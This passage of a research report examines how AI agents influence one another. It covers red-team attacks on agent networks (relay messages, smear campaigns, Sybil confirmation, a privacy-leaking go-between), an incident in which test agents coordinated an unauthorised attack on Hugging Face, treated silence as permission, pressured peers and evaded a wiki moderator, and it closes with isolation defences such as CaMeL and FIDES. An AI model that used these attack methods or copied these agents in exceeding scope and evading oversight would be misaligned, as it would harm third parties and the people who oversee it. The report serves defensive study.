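All six agents complied, but six agents are too few to give strong evidence about the true rate. If each agent independently had a 60% chance of complying, all six would comply in 4.7% of trials (0.6⁶), and a team that tried several versions might well see it happen once. The message asked each agent to choose only one successor, so a single refusal could have ended the chain. With one successor each, the reproduction number can't exceed 1, so to take over a large network an attacker would need each agent to forward the message to several others.

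*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, describes the same result as single messages spreading through more than 100 agents. The original account reports six agents in the test group and more than 100 model calls, so the larger figure may come from confusing the number of agents tested with the number of calls or the size of the platform.

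Shapira and colleagues' agents also obeyed people who had no authority over them, which sometimes affected other agents. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher, who could still edit it, later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. When Ash was reminded to check the constitution, it sent another agent, Flux, a manipulative email to try to make Flux shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

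When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash gave them the link and explained it, although nobody had told it to. Shapira and colleagues say this extended the attacker's control surface to a second agent. That fairly describes the risk, but they don't report that Flux shut down or that any other agent followed the constitution. The case is clear evidence that one agent can expose its peers to hostile rules, but much weaker evidence that the peers will adopt them.

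The link also gets around a defence described earlier, in which software inspects new memories before an agent can load them. The constitution might have been harmless when it was inspected. A safer system would store a fixed copy of the document, or inspect it again every time the agent opened it.

Obedient agents can waste resources even when nobody is trying to steal anything. A researcher told the agents Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens, and designed a protocol for coordinating with each other. They used under 7,000 tokens a day, which is a small amount, but neither agent chose to end the conversation.

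### Borrowed reputation

Microsoft's second attack was a smear campaign. The attacker got one agent to falsely claim on the forum that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote the post and comment on it. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents. The attacker never posted anything, and nothing in the thread pointed to them. The first agent's owner had not approved any of it.

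The agents trusted the claim because of who had posted it and how many others seemed to agree. Microsoft Research describes this as borrowing a trusted agent's reputation. The attacker did not risk its own reputation, so a system that gives low scores for bad behaviour would have lowered the wrong agent's score.

The total of 299 comments from 42 agents overstates how many agents were convinced. The agent that made the accusation wrote 108 of the comments, and the other 41 agents wrote 191, an average of fewer than five each. The attacker had nudged some of the 42, and at least one disagreed, calling the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt". Its comment received more downvotes than upvotes, which made disagreeing risky because agents with low scores could lose their tools.

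Some agents made up evidence, which is more worrying than the number of comments. They claimed, for instance, that the accused agent had been probing for access permissions. The attacker hadn't supplied these false claims, and the opinion models described earlier can't represent agents inventing new ones. Deleting the original post would leave the claims in other agents' comments and memories, where they would look like independent observations.

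In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher impersonated an owner instead of a peer. She changed her display name to the owner's and contacted the agent Ash in a new private channel, and Ash believed her. She invented an emergency in which a named man was trying to harm the owner, and told Ash to spread the word as widely as possible. Ash emailed its entire contact list, and within minutes researchers were asking about the message. The reported responses came from people, so this case shows how readily an agent will broadcast an accusation but not whether other agents would believe it.

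Another attack with a similar aim failed. A researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system update with encoded instructions for other agents. The agent decoded the text, recognized an attempt to steal data and refused. It also refused when the researcher put the instructions in an image. An attack that looks technical may be easier for a model to recognize than an urgent request in plain language from someone who appears to be its owner. This is only a guess, because the two tests differed in several ways.

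### Witnesses who vouch for each other

Microsoft's third attack exploited agents that followed the obvious advice to seek confirmation before acting. The attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names through the normal sign-up. Each contacted the victim separately about the same invented audit and said the other two could confirm it. Security engineers call this a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as several.

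Many agents complied, although Microsoft Research doesn't say how many it tested. One received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds. It replied by naming five agents it had exchanged private messages with, summarizing each conversation, and giving the times and numbers of messages. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt. That is probably the most serious result of the three fake accounts, because the text would stay in the prompt after the conversation ended.

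The agents' mistake was to treat the three messages as independent. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that such an audit is real, and that a message about it is four times as likely to arrive if it is. One message raises the probability to about 4%. Three independent messages raise it to 39%, since

(0.01 × 4³) / (0.01 × 4³ + 0.99) = 0.39

But if one attacker can send three messages as easily as one, the second and third add no evidence, and the agent should stay at 4%. In the earlier formula for correlated voters, ρ is 1 and the three messages count as one.

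Some agents saw this, and one objected that "a chorus is not a credential." But agents often need confirmation from peers, so refusing all of it would go too far. In the running example, the planner could ask for a second source before trusting a new account number. This protects the company if the planner chooses the source, for example by calling the phone number already in the supplier register, but not if it contacts a "bank representative" named in the message it is trying to check.

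Shapira and colleagues found a related problem in agents that made the right decision. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, the two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, and claimed to be their real owner. He said an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rejected the email as social engineering. They confirmed their decision by messaging the Discord account to ask whether it still belonged to their owner, but an impostor would also have answered yes.

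The agents then congratulated each other on both catching the attack. Their agreement added little evidence, because both relied on the same Discord account. Refusing was still reasonable, because an unexpected email from an unknown address is poor evidence that an account has been stolen. The flaw would have mattered only if the account had been stolen, and then the agents would have needed a way to reach their owner other than Discord or email.

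### A helpful go-between

The fourth and least conspicuous attack on Microsoft's platform targeted an agent whose owner had given it sensitive details, including a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact. Without ever writing to the target, the attacker told a third agent to ask about the target's setup and report back, claiming that the third agent was the target's "onboarding buddy".

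The go-between turned the attacker's short instruction into a friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding it. It introduced itself warmly to the target and said it wanted to be useful. The target had no way to know that the attacker existed. Over five messages, it gave the go-between the sensitive details, which the go-between passed to the attacker.

Each agent helped by giving a peer what it seemed to need for a legitimate task. The go-between did more damage by rewriting the request than it would have by copying it, because the rewrite removed the attacker's name and made the request more persuasive. The summaries of the Harlow Paper note had similarly removed the source of the account number. A filter that searched later messages for the attacker's wording would have found nothing.

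A record of who wrote to whom would still show a message from the attacker to the go-between, followed by an exchange between the go-between and the target, and then a reply to the attacker. Microsoft Research recommends keeping this kind of log. Finding the pattern among thousands of ordinary conversations is harder, because agents routinely relay messages for legitimate reasons. It would be simpler to stop the target from giving medical details to any peer without its owner's approval.

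The test does not show how much the go-between mattered. The target might have told the attacker everything if the attacker had asked directly and just as politely. Sending the same questionnaire from the attacker's own account would have settled this.

### Warnings that spread

A few agents on Microsoft's platform became more careful without anyone telling them to. One began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content, though its instructions contained only a general line about protecting its owner's private data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto based on discussions the attacks had started, and it became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed its language when refusing attacks that had previously worked. Some new agents adopted these norms before encountering an attack.

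The shared language is good evidence that the manifesto reached these agents and influenced how they explained their refusals, but weaker evidence that it caused the refusals. The agents had persistent context, so some may have learned from earlier attacks, and the testers didn't compare them with similar agents that had never seen the manifesto. Microsoft Research says resistance improved across the network but gives no before-and-after figures.

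*Agents of Chaos* describes a smaller case where the effect of a warning is easier to follow. A researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. After a routine reminder from their owner to check their email, both posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the researcher was making the same pattern of requests to both of them. Mira agreed, said it would stop complying with such requests from the researcher, and asked their owner for guidance. Doug's message changed what Mira said it would do, but the paper doesn't report a later test of whether Mira kept its word.

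The same channels carry both protective messages and attacks. The manifesto spread through the forum and votes that had spread the false accusation, which was phrased as a warning. Elsewhere on the platform, agents forwarded made-up security alerts to their owners. An agent that readily believes warnings is better protected against real threats but also easier to turn against an innocent peer. Doug's warning to Mira inspired Shapira and colleagues to test whether Ash would spread a false accusation, and it did.

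An agent can handle this by asking what a warning would make it do. A rule against sharing private data without the owner's approval is fairly safe to adopt even if its author is hostile, because at worst the agent becomes less useful. A hostile author could still do some harm with rules that only restrict, by persuading agents to refuse legitimate work. An agent needs evidence before accepting a claim that a particular agent is dangerous, or a rule that requires action, such as the instructions in Ash's constitution to ban people.

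### Whether newer models resist

An earlier Microsoft Research project, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), gives some reason for optimism. In its simulations, agents for up to 100 customers ordered from agents for up to 300 businesses. The paper of the same name lists tactics a dishonest business could use: fake credentials, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors, and basic and strong forms of prompt injection.

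None of these attacks affected the choices of agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, which the accompanying chart labels as Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash generally resisted the attacks, except for the strong prompt injection. Prompt injection diverted all payments to the dishonest business when agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-4B. Huang and colleagues contrast smaller models with frontier ones. Age alone doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-OSS-20B also dates from 2025.

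They also suggest that this resistance may not hold in networks, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune in the marketplace while GPT-5 struggled on the platform with over 100 agents. But this compares different models, since the platform had no Claude agents and the marketplace's chart of manipulation results doesn't include GPT-5. Only GPT-4o was in that chart and also ran on the platform. Microsoft Research also doesn't say which models the six agents in the relay attack used, so older models may explain some of the failures.

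There are still reasons to doubt that the marketplace result would carry over. In the marketplace, a customer's agent had a clear goal, to get the right meal at the lowest price, and the attacks conflicted with that goal. The agent also dealt with sellers, who have an obvious reason to exaggerate. The relay game came from a peer and didn't compete with any task.

*Agents of Chaos* offers indirect evidence about a newer Claude model. The agents it documents sharing the hostile constitution, broadcasting an accusation or getting stuck in a loop with a peer all ran on Kimi K2.5. Doug and Mira, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, rejected the impostor's email, and Doug warned Mira about the file requests. However, the researchers tried different attacks on different agents, and Mira had complied with a stranger's requests until Doug objected.

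Huang and colleagues measured how often sellers' agents accept a loss, though only in negotiations between a single buyer and seller. They used 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 strange bargaining tactics, such as citing an invented treaty on coffee prices, and gave them to a buyer's agent. Sellers running on GPT-5 accepted a loss in 0.5% of negotiations, compared with 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% for Qwen3-4B. Without these tactics, GPT-5 agents made no losing deals in 1,000 rounds.

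Even a 0.5% success rate can matter in a network, because an attacker can try many times. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 39%. If the agents all run on the same model, a tactic that works on one may well work on the rest.

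## Reported incidents of agents influencing one another

Researchers planned all the attacks described so far, but in July 2026, agents at OpenAI influenced each other on a far larger scale without anyone planning it. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant each to work alone in a sandbox (a closed-off virtual computer). About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages anyway, and roughly 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

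*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and received a copy of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts include the agents' written reasoning, so they often show why an agent acted on a peer's message, or at least the reason it gave itself.

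OpenAI set the investigation period, June 26 to July 13, and could remove non-public information. It also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased much of it. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

A bigger problem is that Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They caught these agents making errors and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The researchers warn that the summaries may exaggerate how well those agents coordinated, and they couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

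### How the board grew

ExploitGym gave each agent a program to break into through one specified weakness. Some of these tasks were impossible, which the test's developers had not intended. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were downloading software from the same internal server. It could create folders there, so it put a request for help in a folder's name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

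Excluding files, about 53% of the messages shared information or ideas, 27% asked for something, and only 5% dealt with coordination. Software sorted the messages by patterns in their text, so these percentages are approximate, but they suggest that agents influenced each other mostly by changing what their peers knew.

One newcomer, for example, received a file of notes from the agent that had started the board. According to the notes, somebody had already inspected a piece of source code, so the newcomer decided it didn't need to check. This saved work, but the newcomer would have accepted a false note in the same way.

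At least one false belief shaped the agents' work for days. They had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way. The agent that started the board passed this on to the newcomer as fact. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI used no such scorer. No agent was lying, and some may have drawn the same conclusion from the paper on their own, but the belief apparently persisted despite all their messages.

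Peers did correct some other mistakes. One agent predicted when the next wave of computer restarts would come, and others quickly showed that the prediction was wrong. Another agent later made a similar prediction and persuaded peers to hurry their plans, but no restarts came at the predicted time.

### A coordinator that nobody appointed

The newcomer with the notes called itself PHASEONE[big] (the investigators had to replace part of the name). It had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget left. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of the board's total while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% at first and about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators had become more active.

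Agents often passed on parts of their assignments to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received an assignment that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. The figure counts every agent that received an assignment, whether or not the agent carried it out. Many agents were also already working on the assigned projects before PHASEONE[big] began to organise them.

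Even so, the agent had a great deal of influence, though no operator had given it any authority. Everyone on the board could read everyone else's posts, so the network was a full mesh with no centre. The agent still became a coordinator because it had time, notes and a plan. Just by sending assignments, it moved some way towards the hub position that Abedini and colleagues found most dangerous.

The agents also invented rules for managing shared work, such as "hold" and "veto", and these sometimes restrained them. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked for consent on the board. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. Judging by its name, the agent that vetoed the idea had also found the way into Hugging Face.

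In other cases, agents used the rules as an excuse. One agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. Another found credentials for a cloud service and reasoned that nothing on the board prohibited using them. Both treated silence on the board as permission, although no one there had the authority to give it. An automated search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some raised their concerns on the board instead.

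### Agents that gave up their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the agent that ran them. PHASEONE[big] therefore had several long-running agents find peers with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer.

In an early case, one agent urged another to try something that might permanently crash its computer. The second agent agreed and announced the experiment, but it never reported back, and its transcript ends right after the attempt. Over the next ten minutes, other agents expressed concern and posted warnings against repeating the test, and the group became more cautious about such experiments.

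Another agent, KAM1196A, promised to disable the program it was supposed to break into, which would almost certainly have made it fail its own task. "We should obey collective," it reasoned. It then tried to delay the experiment by two hours. A peer pressed it to keep its word, arguing that KAM1196A had no chance of a good score and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A noted that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but it decided to go ahead. The investigators couldn't confirm that it did.

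An agent with a very large budget left gave in to similar pressure. It worried about losing its own chance, but its peers told it to go ahead, and it concluded that its chance was probably already near zero.

The argument that persuaded these agents was wrong because it relied on a scorer that didn't exist. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents could have passed just by submitting answers they already knew how to produce. The false belief had seemed harmless, but agents used it to pressure their peers, probably while believing it themselves.

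The agent that had proposed a different series of risky experiments prepared to run one itself, but cancelled it minutes before finishing its task. It had calculated that the danger to its own result outweighed what the other agents would learn.

### Joining the attack

Early on July 11, an agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join the attack. The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. The second figure covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, though some may have taken part only briefly.

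Agents often recognised that they were going beyond their assignment. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. The investigators checked for this in only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time, so they can't say what share of agents recognised it. Agents that raised ethical doubts rarely acted on them.

One agent refused to take part because it judged that a peer had probably uploaded malicious datasets. Another kept attacking but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. The doubts and the refusal don't seem to have slowed the other agents. In Triedman and colleagues' experiments, one agent's refusal similarly had little effect on its team.

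A third agent admitted that the attack was out of scope but gave its reasons for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The impossible task and the example of its peers are both possible causes, and the incident alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Was it trust?

OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a very long time, and messages that caused peers to deviate from their goals. Its figures mainly concern the first two causes. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Agents with more computing effort available were also more likely to take part.

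This is strong evidence about what brought agents to the board, but not about why they followed each other once there. It also means that the 90% describes agents that were mostly stuck and already looking for a way around the test. By this report's definition, many of them were compromised before they read any messages, because they were pursuing an aim that OpenAI hadn't given them. A payments agent with a solvable task and a clear instruction might behave quite differently.

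Shared training is another possible explanation for agents behaving alike. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal research model, and copies of one model may do the same thing without influencing each other. The main message board's founder didn't know that some agents had set up a smaller one about five hours earlier. Two agents also invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently independently. A third agent later inspected a peer's mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the convention. Without access to the agents' reasoning, all three mailboxes would have looked like a habit spreading from agent to agent.

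Independent invention is a much weaker explanation for the attack on Hugging Face, because hundreds of agents joined within hours of a particular discovery appearing on the board. The post clearly contributed to the attack, but it might have done so because it was useful, regardless of who wrote it.

The agents' stated reasons suggest that they joined mainly because they expected it to be useful. AI agents classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. They found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. Usefulness also overlaps with trust, since an agent may expect to find something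 useful at Hugging Face because its peers said so.

Training to collaborate would be a cause of trust more than an alternative to it. OpenAI trains its models to exchange information through an official tool, and believes that they generalised from this to improvised channels. In some training runs, agents left notes for themselves on shared systems. Other agents that found the notes inferred that they were not alone, and training then reinforced this use of shared systems.

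Such a habit can also persist after the messages are deleted. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the server and erased an earlier board, but agents built a new one within about two days. OpenAI notes that it had trained the research model while an earlier board was in use. Deleting the notes couldn't remove what the model had learned from using them. The company plans to train its models to resist hostile messages sent over unverified channels.

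The agents sometimes questioned who had written a message. On July 13, one admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action. Another raised the concern that anyone could post under any name on the board. An agent then proposed signing important messages with a cryptographic key. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages, under 1% of the total. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The proposal came two days after most agents had joined the attack, and a signature could not have shown that the attack was permissible.

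OpenAI could separate these explanations by running saved copies of an agent from just before it read about the way into Hugging Face. Some copies would read the news in a peer's post, others would read the identical text on an anonymous web page, and the rest would read nothing. Comparing the behavior of the first two groups would measure the effect of trust in peers, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of the information itself.

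Repeating the test with solvable tasks would show how much the result depended on the agents being stuck. Using a discovery that could help only with other agents' tasks would test the role of common interest, and using agents that run on a different company's model would test the role of shared training. The existing transcripts can't replace this experiment, because the investigators analyzed only agents that had used the board. The experiment would also not be easy to run on the main model, which OpenAI has deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers.

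### Message boards on public wikis

In September 2026, independent researchers disclosed that agents had built an earlier message board on DSEWiki, a little-used German wiki for software developers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks under 3,700 names. Most of the activity came in the week from June 16, with about 13,000 edits, according to a timeline on Willison's weblog.

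These agents were probably working on a timed web search. That is how the researchers' own summary, quoted in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes the task, although Ars Technica describes it as likely a test of hacking ability. If the summary is right, agents can start using an improvised board without being given a hacking task. The activity had died out by June 22, four days before the start of the period that OpenAI opened to Wijk and colleagues.

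An ninh Thủ đô's *Nhóm tác nhân AI có liên hệ với OpenAI sử dụng wiki* (2026) reports that agents that received a question early sometimes left the answer for others that would get it later. The Vietnamese newspaper also notes that the researchers had the agents' public posts but not their reasoning. The researchers could therefore see that an answer was available, but not whether a later agent that gave the same answer had used it or found the answer by itself.

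When a human moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent posted an apparent warning about it, and agents started making backup copies with names that began with "ZZZ". Some may have acted on the warning, and others may have seen the deletions themselves.

Messages on the July board began with "zz", a habit that Mowshowitz thinks came from the wiki. The evidence that it spread from one group of agents to the other is thin. On the wiki, the prefix put a page at the end of the list, where the moderator would reach it last, while on the July board it put a message at the top, because the agents' usual tool listed entries in reverse order. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the founder may have copied the prefix from a software folder whose name began with it. The researchers who studied the wiki also thought that its agents ran on a different model from the one behind the Hugging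 Face attack, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026).

It is also harder to know whether an agent wrote a post on a public wiki. Anyone could edit DSEWiki under any name, so a person could have posed as an agent, and the 3,700 names may not belong to 3,700 different agents. In this case, there is good evidence that agents wrote the posts. About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, many of the names referred to OpenAI, and OpenAI confirmed that its agents had written to the site.

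The evidence for later finds is much weaker. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the sites have only a handful of posts, and the volunteers can't tell who was running the agents. Now that the story is public, a prankster could also write such posts. Counting these sites as further cases of agents influencing each other would require server records showing that agents wrote the posts, and some sign that other agents read them and changed what they did.

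## Isolation designs and what can be proved about them

Training makes a model harder to fool, but no developer can promise that a model will never believe a false note. Isolation designs use ordinary software to limit what happens when an agent eventually does. Because that software follows fixed rules, researchers can prove some things about it, but the rules also block a good deal of legitimate work.

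### The confused deputy and least privilege

Norm Hardy named the confused deputy problem in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users choose a file for its debugging output. When a user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had used its own permission to change a file the user had no right to change, and it had no way to detect that it was acting on someone else's behalf.

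The standard advice on permissions is the principle of least privilege, which is to give each component only the access its job requires. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, limited each agent in a six-agent system to the tools for its role and report that this removed every path to privilege escalation. The advice is sound, but their result is weak evidence for it because their workshop slides give little detail on method.

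It doesn't solve Hardy's problem, though, because the deputy needs its permission to do its job. The compiler had to write its statistics, and the payments agent has to reach the bank. The company in the running example already follows the principle, since the researcher has no access to the bank, but the false note still leads to a payment.

Permissions also combine when agents communicate. Ji and colleagues recall a known attack on phones in which one app can read email credentials, another can use the internet, and together they leak the credentials. Checking each app's permissions separately wouldn't reveal the danger, so some part of the system has to track the information that passes between them.

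### Integrity labels

In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba worked out rules for tracking how far a computer system can trust its data. In the version of his model that suits agents best, every piece of data has an integrity label, and an output takes the lowest label among its inputs:

label(output) = min(label(input 1), label(input 2), …)

A sensitive action requires a high label. Suppose there are two labels, 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted. In the running example, the email that the researcher reads comes from outside, so it has label 0. The researcher's note therefore gets 0, and so does the message the planner writes after reading it. The writer's payment request and the payments agent's call to the bank inherit the 0. The bank tool requires a 1, so the software refuses the call.

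No model has to detect that the note is false. The note's persuasiveness and the number of agents that repeat it also make no difference, because the minimum of any number of zeros is zero.

The rule treats an honest note the same way. If Harlow Paper has changed banks, the researcher's correct report still gets a 0 and the software refuses the payment. Ordinary invoices also arrive by email, so the company couldn't pay any of them until a person had approved the payment or raised the label, a step security engineers call endorsement.

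A finer rule can reduce this drawback by checking each argument of a tool call separately. The company could require a 1 for the account number, which the payments agent would take from the supplier register, and accept a 0 for the amount up to some limit. The false note would then not affect where the money goes, though a false invoice could still affect how much the company pays.

The labels also tend to fall over time. After the planner has read one web page, everything it writes for the rest of the task gets a 0, including messages unrelated to the page. This is called label creep, and most of the designs below are attempts to slow it down.

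### Planning before reading

One way to keep the planner's label high is to have it finish the plan before anyone opens the email. Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models for this purpose in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the idea into a full system, CaMeL, in 2025. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe it in *CaMeLoT*, it works like this:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. It never sees the results of the plan's steps.
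2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools and stores their results in variables.
3. When a step requires understanding a text, such as finding the amount on an invoice, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
4. The interpreter tags every variable with where its value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written by the developer examines these tags and allows or refuses the call.

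The first three steps guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that text from outside can affect which of the program's existing branches runs but cannot add a step. An emailed instruction to send the company's contracts to a stranger has no effect, because the program contains no such step.

The email can still change the values in the variables, as with the false account number. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that controls a front door. The owner asked it to give his daughter access, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL made the right plan, but text in the message substituted the attacker's ID, so the agent gave the attacker access.

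The fourth step exists to prevent this. A policy could refuse access to any ID from a message, but it would then also refuse the real daughter. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with and without policies. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when the agent ran on MiMo-v2.5. With them, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its task completion rate fell sharply.

Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the program before it runs. They convert the program into a map of every path it could take, then use a standard verification tool to look for a path that breaks a rule. One rule forbids the agent to send money if the recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. If the tool finds a violation, the planner can revise the program. Before any agent opened an email, the company would learn that a plan relied on the researcher for the account number. The method treats loops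 cautiously, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

### When safe agents form an unsafe team

CaMeL's guarantee for a single agent doesn't carry over to a team of agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gave an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent their own copies of CaMeL, all running on GPT-5.2. The user asked the agents to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to also email the data to an outsider.

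The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their original plans, as CaMeL guarantees. But the orchestrator inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the message as a request from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the hidden instruction as part of that request and wrote a plan that included the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

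They also prove that in any team with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, some request will let that data into an agent's instructions, provided users can ask for tasks in which one step's result feeds into the next. If the agent that uses the tool can call another agent, the user can ask it to pass the result to that agent. If it can't, the agent above it can call it twice and put the first result into the second request.

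Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and data, which stays hidden in variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so each agent's plan depends only on trusted text. Replacing every call to an agent with that agent's own plan gives a single plan for the whole team that depends only on the user's request.

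Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, a widely used set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL.

The drop from 0.2% to zero is about nine attacks out of 4,745, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous boundary laundering is. The attack goals came from a benchmark for single agents, and an attacker who knew about the weakness could target it, as the researchers did with the job applicants. The benchmark is also getting too easy. Without any protection, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, so a defence could not improve its result.

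*Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this problem when testing limits on what one agent can delegate to another. It inserts the malicious tool call directly, as if the model had already been fooled. This is a better test of an isolation design, because the design is meant to work even when the model fails.

Another limit of the zero for multi-CaMeL is that it covers added actions but not false values, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran every agent without policies. At the company, the planner would send the payments agent a clean instruction to pay the invoice, with the researcher's account number in a variable. The money would go to the wrong account even though the payments agent's privileged model would never read the note.

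### How much work CaMeL gets done

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while keeping comparable task performance. Developers of competing defences have since rerun CaMeL and confirmed that it stops nearly all attacks, but they found that its task performance was not comparable. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks and completed 31.0% of tasks, and in *Kairos* (2026) CaMeL completed fewer than half.

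These developers had a reason to make CaMeL look bad, but *MetaPermit* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't involve bias. Its tests ran on MiniMax-M2.7, which often failed to produce the output CaMeL needs. In 5,581 cases, both the attack and the user's task failed, and in 4,706 of these the agent stopped after at most two tool calls. CaMeL's attack rate in those runs was therefore low partly because the agent didn't do the work.

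Stronger models lose less performance under CaMeL. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and by 0.85 for those two. One of CaMeL's creators, Ilia Shumailov, worked on this study, so any bias here would probably favor CaMeL.

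Most of the remaining failures happened because the plan was fixed before an agent learned something new. In some cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The agent above it had already written its program, so it carried on with the wrong data. Fixing the plan early protects the planner from false reports, but it also prevents the planner from responding to accurate information.

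### Letting the planner read at a price

FIDES, a Microsoft system, gives the planner more freedom. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, let it work step by step like an ordinary agent, while software labels everything it sees:

1. When a tool returns something with a lower label than the planner's current context, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
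2. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, or have a quarantined model extract something from it, without reading it.
3. If it has to read the content, it can open the variable. Its own label then drops, which limits what it can do afterwards.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels. A consequential action, such as a payment, requires trusted inputs. A call that sends data out can instead qualify if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

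Secrecy labels combine much as integrity labels do. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

The formal proof shows that secret data cannot flow directly to someone who isn't allowed to see it, but it doesn't cover what an observer could infer from the order or timing of the agent's tool calls. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker property because a stronger one would forbid almost any public action after the agent has read a secret.

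In their AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its checks turned off, and none with the checks on. These counts exclude cases they judged by hand not to be real successes, including attacks that altered a text without changing the agent's plan. An attack that put a false account number in a report could be excluded for that reason.

The share of ordinary tasks completed was as follows:

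| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with labels and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
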